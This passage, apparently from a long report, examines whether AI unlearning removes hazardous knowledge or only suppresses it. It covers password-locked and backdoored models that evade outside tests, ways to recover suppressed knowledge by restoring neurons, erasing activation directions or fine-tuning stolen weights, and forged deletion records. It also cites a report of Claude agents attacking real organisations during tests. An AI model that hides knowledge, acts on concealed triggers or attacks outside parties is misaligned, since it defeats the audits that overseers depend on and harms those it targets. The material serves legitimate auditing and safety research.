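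OpenAI has similar arrangements. In May 2026, its *Cyber Safety* warned that the service might pass cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, an older model. Its *Cybersecurity checks* adds that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so a result from one doesn't carry over to the other.

A tester who looks for these switches can see them all, but a company can also weaken answers silently. The system card for Fable 5 described a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would still respond, but with "interventions to limit Claude’s effectiveness" that users could not see. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologized and said it would instead openly pass such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The restriction did not concern weapons, and Fable 5's biology and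 cybersecurity filters did notify users. But a tester who received a poor answer to a restricted request could not have told whether the model was weak or Anthropic had limited it.

### Knowledge behind a password

The bound on the tester's advantage requires H and L to answer every query alike. A model could meet this condition on almost every query and break it only for people who know a secret. Roger, who developed the held-out-facts test with Deeb, has worried about a model that seems to have forgotten its hazardous knowledge but gives it out when the prompt contains a password. If the model also resisted fine-tuning, their test would indicate that the knowledge was gone when it was still in the weights.

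If a password unlocks the suppressed knowledge, the tester would have to guess it. A password of four words drawn at random from a list of 2,000 has 16 trillion possible combinations, so 100,000 guesses would have about one chance in 160 million of finding it. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that no efficient test using only queries can find.

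A developer could have an innocent reason to build a password-locked model, such as serving both the public and approved specialists with one set of weights. But the worry depends on the lock resisting fine-tuning, which Roger considers hopeless against an attacker who has the weights and decent resources. A customer of a hosted service can change far fewer training settings, so a weaker defence might be enough there.

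### What a failed search is worth

None of this makes outside tests useless. It makes their two possible results unequal in value. Imagine a battery of prompts, repeated samples and fine-tuning jobs that finds nothing in 95% of models from which the knowledge is gone and in 60% of models that only hide it. The other 5% of the first group are false alarms, caused by lucky guesses, hints in the prompts or a generous judge. In 200 models, half of each kind, the counts would be:

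| Invented rates | Battery finds nothing | Battery recovers knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with the knowledge removed | 95 | 5 |
| 100 models with the knowledge suppressed | 60 | 40 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of removal after a failed search, and of suppression after a recovery:

P(removed | nothing found) = 95 / (95 + 60) ≈ 61%

P(suppressed | knowledge recovered) = 40 / (40 + 5) ≈ 89%

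The tester began at 50% in both cases. A failed search raises the probability of removal by 11 points, while a recovery raises the probability of suppression by 39. The tester's prior belief about the developer's method affects the final probability more than the battery does. If only one in ten claims of successful unlearning is true, a failed search raises the probability of removal from 10% to about 15%. If the developer filtered the training data, and the tester thinks such filtering works eight times in ten, the same failed search raises it from 80% to 86%.

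Repeating the same battery of tests doesn't resolve whether knowledge was suppressed or removed. Five independent failures to elicit the knowledge could raise the probability of removal from 50% to about 91%, but repeated failures aren't independent, because suppression that withstood the battery once will probably withstand it again. A different kind of test, such as fine-tuning after prompting has failed, adds more evidence because it may elicit knowledge that the first test could not.

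The 95% and 60% are invented, but researchers could measure real rates on open-weight models by training some without the knowledge, suppressing it in others by several methods, and giving both groups to testers who don't know which is which. Published results already allow rough estimates. In the study by Diamant and colleagues, an attack using the weights brought back biology knowledge in seven unlearned models, and text-only attacks brought it back in one of those seven. If all seven still held the knowledge, the text-only attacks missed it in six, or 86%. With that rate in place of 60%, a failed search raises the probability that the knowledge is gone only from 50% to about 53%.

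Fine-tuning seems to miss suppressed knowledge much less often. In Ataee and Triantafillou's results, given earlier, biology knowledge came back in all five of the Llama models that still worked on other subjects. But five successes in a row are consistent with a miss rate as high as 45%, by the same formula that bounds a run of failures in repeated sampling.

Rates from small open models may not apply to a large commercial one. A developer can also run the same tests before release and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Nearly every suppressed model would then pass too, and the tester would learn little from a search that found nothing. Ren and colleagues write that no theory currently guarantees removal from a language model and that no experimental method conclusively verifies it. Evidence from inside the model, covered in the next section, can help distinguish removal from suppression,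 but ordinary customers don't have access to it.

### Whether suppression is enough

A developer might argue that if nobody can get the knowledge out, it doesn't matter whether the weights hold it. Ren and colleagues partly agree, arguing that suppression may be enough for commercial products if the model doesn't reproduce the knowledge under expected conditions of use, and that developers can even prefer suppression where it meets practical needs.

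This reply is strong for a closed service, because the bound *q* × *e* limits an attacker as much as a tester with the same access. If *e* is 0.000001, an attacker who sends 100,000 queries to H is at most ten percentage points more likely to obtain the openings than one who sends the same queries to L. The developer can also watch the traffic, close suspicious accounts and repair a filter after a leak. Suppression also lets the company keep the knowledge for approved users.

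Still, "expected conditions of use" is a poor standard for weapons knowledge, since attackers will use the model in unexpected ways. There are also many attackers. If a thousand of them send 100,000 queries each, the total is 100 million, and the bound no longer limits what they might obtain as a group. The small value of *e* is also an assumption, and real unlearning methods have mostly failed to achieve it.

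The difference between suppression and removal matters if someone steals the weights. Routers, classifiers and draft rejection run in software around the model, so a thief who copies only the weights leaves them behind. Xie and colleagues state that their method assumes the router controls all access to the main model. Suppression inside the weights is copied with them, but the thief can keep fine-tuning the model until the suppression is undone. If the knowledge had been removed, the thief would have to find suitable data and teach the model the subject from scratch.

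Tuning access weakens the reply less severely. The developer can screen training files and repeat the unlearning after every tuning job, but both steps have to work every time. The developer's own later training could also bring the knowledge back, and a developer who believes it is gone may not check for it.

Releasing a model's weights exposes suppressed knowledge just as theft would. If a company keeps a model closed for two years and then releases the weights because the model is outdated, anyone who can retrain it can recover the knowledge the company suppressed. A statement that the model "no longer knows" the subject would make the release look safer than it is, and the company can't take the weights back.

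The claim can also do harm while the service is still closed, by justifying lighter safeguards. Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its capability. It judged Claude Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research tasks, so it gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those on the older Opus 4.8. It applied filters like Fable 5's to the more capable Opus 5.5. This policy makes sense if the lower capability is real. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that it counted suppressed knowledge as missing, but a company that did so would be removing a second layer of protection because suppression appeared to work.

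Suppose suppression lets one hostile prompt in 1,000 through and a filter lets one in 100 through. If they fail independently, one prompt in 100,000 gets past both. A developer that drops the filter in the mistaken belief that the knowledge is gone makes leaks a hundred times as common. If the knowledge had really been removed, dropping the filter would add little risk, because there would be nothing to extract. The developer can check whether the knowledge is gone before relaxing the filter, since it can retrain its own weights without the limits that customers face.

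## What weights and activations add

A researcher who has a model's weights can run it without filters or routers, stop it partway through an answer, change the numbers inside it and run it again. Several tests use this access to look for knowledge that the model never writes out. They can detect suppressed knowledge that questions alone would miss, but they also give some wrong results, and most work best with a second model for comparison.

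### Reading the answer before the last layer

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. For each token it keeps a running total of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads this total and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for each token that could come next:

score of a token = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

where the *h* values are the residual stream and the *w* values are fixed weights that belong to that token. A higher score means a higher probability. A researcher can apply the same formula to the total after layer 12 or layer 24, as if the model had stopped there. This technique, the logit lens, gives a rough idea of the word the model is heading for.

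Suppose a developer has used NPO on the Caro-Kann opening, and the researcher reads the probability of the correct move at three depths.

| After layer (invented figures) | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Never-taught baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 32 (last) | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The unlearned model gets most of the way to the right move, then loses it in the last eight layers. A customer would see only the final output, shown in the bottom row.

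A right answer in the middle layers is good evidence of suppression if the baseline doesn't produce it too. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Early layers may store information in a form that the output formula can't read. RMU scrambles the activations at a layer the developer picks, so later layers may never assemble the answer even if the weights still hold it.

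### Training a classifier on the activations

In its simplest form, a probe (a classifier trained on the activations) calculates

P(true) = σ(v · h + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the list *v* and the number *b*. To test the sixty openings, a researcher writes each one down twice, once with the correct first move and once with a wrong one, and records the activations for all 120 statements. The probe trains on thirty openings and then has to pick the true statements about the other thirty.

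The split matters because a probe can learn the answers itself. It has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only sixty training statements, so it can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, and a perfect score on those statements is not evidence that the model has the knowledge. Even on new openings, the probe might succeed because the true statements tend to contain the more common moves. To check for this, the researcher can train another probe on the activations of a never-taught baseline. If that probe does just as well, the first probe's success came from the wording of the statements.

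Probes also miss knowledge. Li and colleagues trained one on a model they had unlearned with RMU, and it did little better than guessing. But in other experiments, brief retraining restored the biology scores of RMU models, so the weights probably still held the knowledge in a form the probe couldn't read from the activations.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to measure how much unlearning had removed. They trained a probe on the output of every layer to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set, rather than to look for answers. The texts came from TOFU, which uses invented authors, and a second benchmark of BBC news articles and Harry Potter material. The probes could still pick out the forget set after every major unlearning method tested, even where Forget Quality, the standard score, suggested success.

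To put a number on what was left, they compared the model before and after unlearning. Let *Y* be the label (in the forget set or not), *B* the activations before unlearning and *U* the activations after it. Goel and colleagues split up I, the mutual information between the activations and the label:

I(Y; B) = information only in B + information in both

I(Y; U) = information only in U + information in both

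They call information found only in *B* "unlearned knowledge" and information found in both *B* and *U* "residual knowledge." To estimate residual knowledge, they train two probes on the final layer, one reading *B* and the other reading *U*, and require them to give the same answers. The estimate is the uncertainty about the label minus the probes' average error, both in bits.

If half the texts belong to the forget set, the uncertainty about a text's label is 1 bit. Suppose the two probes have an average error of 0.3 bits, and the activations before unlearning carried 0.9 bits about the label. Then at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits survived, and unlearning removed at most 0.2. These are bounds because better probes might find more.

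Models with more residual knowledge were also more vulnerable to known attacks that try to reconstruct the deleted data. That link makes the measure useful, but it can still detect recognition without knowledge. A model might recognize "Caro-Kann" as the name of a chess opening, and so separate chess texts from football texts, without knowing the move. A model never trained on the forget set might also show some residual knowledge by this measure. A simple probe on one layer can miss what fine-tuning would recover, so a residual near zero is not enough to certify unlearning, though Goel and colleagues suggest it could be.

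### Fourteen models out of twenty-three

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 23, 2026) is the largest internal study of unlearned models. It analyzes them at the level of single neurons. Both authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

A neuron in a language model calculates one number from the residual stream, its activation, and multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers. The result goes into the running total. If *a* is a neuron's activation and **v** its fixed list, a layer's neurons together add

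a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + a₃**v**₃ + …

A model's activations change with every text, while its weights stay the same. Researchers had largely given up on studying individual neurons because one neuron often responds to unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap looked at how neurons affect the model's output as well as what activates them. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Disabling that neuron to remove hacking knowledge would also damage some Bible knowledge.

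The unlearning study tested 23 published checkpoints, all put through unlearning by other researchers, on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. In the standard multiple-choice test, some checkpoints scored close to chance.

They then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A model that had lost the knowledge would rank it first about a quarter of the time, or more often if the wording gives the answer away. A comparison with a model never taught the material would have shown how much of the excess over a quarter comes from wording.

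A customer could run much the same test on a service that reported enough log-probabilities. Shone and Dunlap needed the weights to learn how the low scores came about, and they found two mechanisms.

The first group of methods works like a backdoor triggered by hacking-related text. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, certain neurons in these models fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, but still fire weakly on other text. Their output is noise that disrupts the model's calculation of the answer. The methods that score best on the standard test belong to this group.

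The second mechanism, used by gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, blocks the answer before the model outputs it. The models seem to calculate the right answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end, much like the invented model in the table above. 凤凰网 reported that a group of neurons already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with TAR. Because these neurons respond to all text, the change also damages how the model handles ordinary text.

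### Putting a few dozen neurons back

Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen neurons, about one in ten thousand, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

The restored neurons came from a model that knew the answers, but they probably did not bring the knowledge with them. Restoring neurons picked at random did almost nothing. In the companion study, which tried to delete single facts, 15 of 18 facts took between 44 and 273 neurons each. If one fact is spread over that many neurons, a few dozen could hardly hold the answers to a large set of hacking questions. It is much more likely that, before they were restored, these neurons were blocking answers the model still knew.

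The companion study also included a case in which the model did lose a fact. After the researchers interfered with the neurons the model uses to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A tester would expect a model that doesn't know the answer to respond this way, with a plausible wrong answer based on the remaining clues.

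### Taking out one direction

A direction is a list of numbers as long as the residual stream. If *d* is a direction of length 1, a researcher can erase it from the activations *h* with

h′ = h − (h · d) d

which leaves everything at right angles to *d* unchanged. This helps if unlearning works by adding the same disturbance to every question about a subject.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) reported that RMU mostly works by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the model processes hazardous text. Removing the junk with a simple intervention largely restored the model's ability to write coherently on hazardous topics. The note was based on a few days of informal work, and writing coherently about a subject is easier than answering questions about it correctly.

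K-FADE and CUT, two of the unlearning methods in Shone and Dunlap's study, which measured answers, shift the activations for cybersecurity questions in one shared direction. When the researchers erased that direction, the correct answer ranked first for 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. A single direction shared by every question can't contain the individual answers, so the model must have supplied them. The checkpoints' original 32% to 47% was below the "most questions" threshold, so a tester with only log-probabilities might have counted them as successfully unlearned. The true number of models that kept their knowledge may therefore well be higher than fourteen.

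Refusal can also depend on a direction in a model's activations, but usually not in unlearned models. The LessWrong post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a search for refusal directions in checkpoints from six unlearning methods, all applied to WMDP's biology material. Only one checkpoint had a clean refusal direction, and erasing it cut refusals from 98% to zero. A researcher who relied on this test alone might have concluded that the other checkpoints had lost the knowledge.

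### What the study leaves open

Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They didn't test any of Anthropic's commercial models, and a company could use other methods or combine several. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show that any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. In the other nine models, the knowledge may be gone, or it may be in a form this test doesn't detect.

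The study suggests why methods that hide knowledge do well on the benchmark. A developer unlearns WMDP's cybersecurity subject using one collection of texts, but the test covers the whole subject. A method that removed only what those texts contain would leave other hacking facts in place and do only moderately well. A trigger that reacts to anything about hacking makes the model fail even on facts the developer never listed. According to Infobae, the researchers doubt that a finished model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge outside the list, and they propose separating such knowledge during training, as GRAM does with its modules.

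They also ran a blind comparison of how much internal access helps. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, and it examined 68 small add-ons that change a model's behavior. Fifty-eight hid something, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model would hint at but never say, and ten were clean. The auditor went through each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits of the 58 |
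|---|---|
| The model's answers | 40% |
| Answers, and pushing the model along the directions that training changed most | 61% |
| The same, and readings from neurons | 75% |

One model brought up Israeli cooking only if the date was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared in an answer, but with neuron readings the auditor found it all three times. The table supports the case for access to weights, although the same model acted as auditor and judge. The task was also to find behavior that somebody had added, and a fact that the developer claims to have removed leaves fewer clues about where to look.

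### Measuring ignorance without the earlier version

Several of these tests compare the model with its own earlier version. An auditor may not have that version, and a model trained on filtered data never had one. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the need for this comparison.

Peleg and colleagues write many questions about one subject and pair each with a version that doesn't name the subject. For example, "Who is Harry Potter's best friend?" could become "Who is the boy's best friend?" They then subtract the second version's activations from the original's, which should leave what the name adds. They expect these differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, because every question draws on the same stored knowledge, and to scatter if it doesn't.

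To measure the scatter, they divide the questions into ten groups and average the differences within each group. They then scale each average to length 1 and calculate

scatter = average over pairs of groups of ‖d₁ − d₂‖²

where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of the two groups in a pair. The score runs from 0 for identical directions to 2.

Peleg and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors. The scatter was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by 1.2 points on average. Part of that gap comes from picking the layer where the two subjects differed most, but they report that always using the layer 80% of the way through the model worked as well.

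A subject a model knows well, such as Harry Potter, is easy to tell apart from one it doesn't know, such as an author nobody has heard of. Hazardous knowledge probably lies in between, since a model may have been trained on a few papers about a subject and retained half of them. Running the scatter test on models trained without a subject would be a fairer trial. Peleg and colleagues write that training such models is too expensive to provide a proper reference, but O'Brien and colleagues have already trained some.

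The results for unlearned models were weaker. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, and attacked the resulting models in four ways. When the attacker put worked examples in the prompt, higher scatter went with less recovery. The rank correlation was −0.51 over about 45 runs, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in recovery. For other attacks the relationship could run the other way, so a model that looks safer by this measure might be easier to attack.

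RMU could also make the measure misleading. It pushes the activations for every question about the targeted knowledge towards the same point, so the differences might line up whether or not the model still has that knowledge.

### A before-and-after pair

A developer could give an auditor two models, one from just before the unlearning and one from after it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject by comparing the models from before and after the training (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). The auditor could use this comparison to check whether the unlearning targeted chess openings. If the developer claimed that it had filtered chess out from the start, traces of a late round of chess training would contradict the claim.

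A pair of models also lets the auditor measure change, but that change must be compared with a reference too, as *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) showed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 texts, then tried to make the models forget 200 of them. Because those 200 texts came from the fine-tuning data, the researchers could repeat the fine-tuning without them and get a reference model known not to have trained on them at that stage.

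A common test measures whether a score based on the model's predictions can distinguish deleted texts from texts the model never saw. The result, called the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen deleted text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. At 0.5 the test can't tell them apart, which many researchers interpret as successful forgetting. In the experiment with Qwen and a collection of books, the retrained model should have scored 0.5 but scored 0.257 because the comparison texts came from a different pool than the deleted ones. An auditor relying on that result would have accused an honest developer. When Gulati and Wunder used comparison texts from the same pool, the AUC rose to 0.523.

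They also check whether unlearning moved the model as far as retraining did. *L* stands for the model's average prediction error on some texts:

shift = (L after unlearning − L before) / (L after retraining − L before, on the deleted texts)

To pass, a model must shift by at least 0.5 on the deleted texts and by no more than 0.2 in either direction on the texts it should keep. Suppose retraining raises the error on deleted texts about chess clubs from 1.0 to 2.0, and unlearning raises it to 1.6. That is a shift of 0.6, which is large enough. But if unlearning also raises the error on football clubs from 1.0 to 1.3, the shift there is 0.3 and the model fails. In the one setting where the comparison texts proved sound from the start, none of the three methods passed all the checks in any configuration.

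This procedure works for fine-tuning data because retraining takes little compute. For knowledge from pretraining, the developer would have to repeat the whole run without the hazardous texts, and hardly any developer would pay for that at full size. The developer could do a smaller run, as Roland and colleagues did with GRAM, but the auditor would then have to trust that the result holds at full size.

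Sharing the earlier model is also risky, since it still has all the hazardous knowledge. Gulati and Wunder add that someone with both versions may be able to tell which texts the developer deleted, even if the new model no longer shows signs of them. With weapons research, that would give them a list of the most useful papers. For both reasons, the two models probably have to stay on the developer's own machines.

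### Vetted fine-tuning and evaluators inside the company

A developer could also give a vetted tester a fine-tuning service without the screening, safety checks and repeated unlearning that can spoil a relearning test, while keeping the weights on its own servers. The tester would set the learning rate, save the model every few steps and receive log-probabilities for any answer. This would fix most of the problems with ordinary hosted fine-tuning, including the risk that relearning appears to fail only because the service undid it. If the test used harmless topics, such as chess clubs, in place of hazardous ones, the developer would give away very little.

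This arrangement still depends on the developer connecting the tester to the model it sells. An evaluator who works inside the company can check the file the service loads, run the internal tests on it and retrain a copy. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Whether this access can settle a claim about removed knowledge depends on the terms. An evaluator who can only chat with the model can do no more than a customer. The evaluator needs the weights of the deployed model and its earlier version, enough computing power to retrain them and permission to publish a bad result.

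SC World's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organizations during tests. The agreement shows that a company can give outsiders access to sensitive material without publishing it, though investigating what a model did is a different task from searching its weights.

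Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

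That passage of the Act does not mention weights. The AI Office could argue that checking a removal claim requires access to them, and a developer could reply that an API is enough. The previous section's material on hidden knowledge would support the AI Office. Only the Commission and the experts it picks hold the power, so university researchers and customers gain nothing from it directly.

### Signed records of deletion

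A developer might prefer to provide proof instead of access. The simplest proof uses a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one weight in the file produces a completely different hash. The developer publishes the hash of the weights that an evaluator examined, and an inspector can later confirm that the file on the server is the same.

Customers never see the weights file, so they would need proof that each answer came from weights with the published hash. A developer can prove this cryptographically without revealing the weights, but producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, which makes it impractical for every reply from a large model.

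A developer can also sign a record of the training itself, with hashes of the data and of the weights at regular intervals. An inspector repeats the training for a few randomly chosen intervals and checks that the results match. For a filtered model, this could show that no chess book was in the data, but not that the model knows no chess openings, because a novel with a chess scene might have passed the filter. Similarly, a signed record that a module no longer exists in the public model doesn't show that the module was destroyed, since the developer may keep another copy.

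Such records can also be false. In 2024, researchers divided existing checks on unlearning into two kinds. In one, data owners plant a hidden pattern in their data and test whether the model still reacts to it. In the other, the developer supplies a record of its calculations for someone else to repeat. The researchers built attacks that let a dishonest developer pass either kind of check while keeping what it had promised to delete. In one attack, the developer trains on batches of permitted data that change the weights in nearly the same way as the forbidden data would.

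The experiments used models much smaller than a commercial language model. The trick should also be harder with arbitrary facts, because ordinary text is unlikely to teach a model that a particular chess club opened in 1897. An inspector can avoid relying on the record by retraining the finished model on half of the clubs and asking it about the other half, but this requires access to the model.
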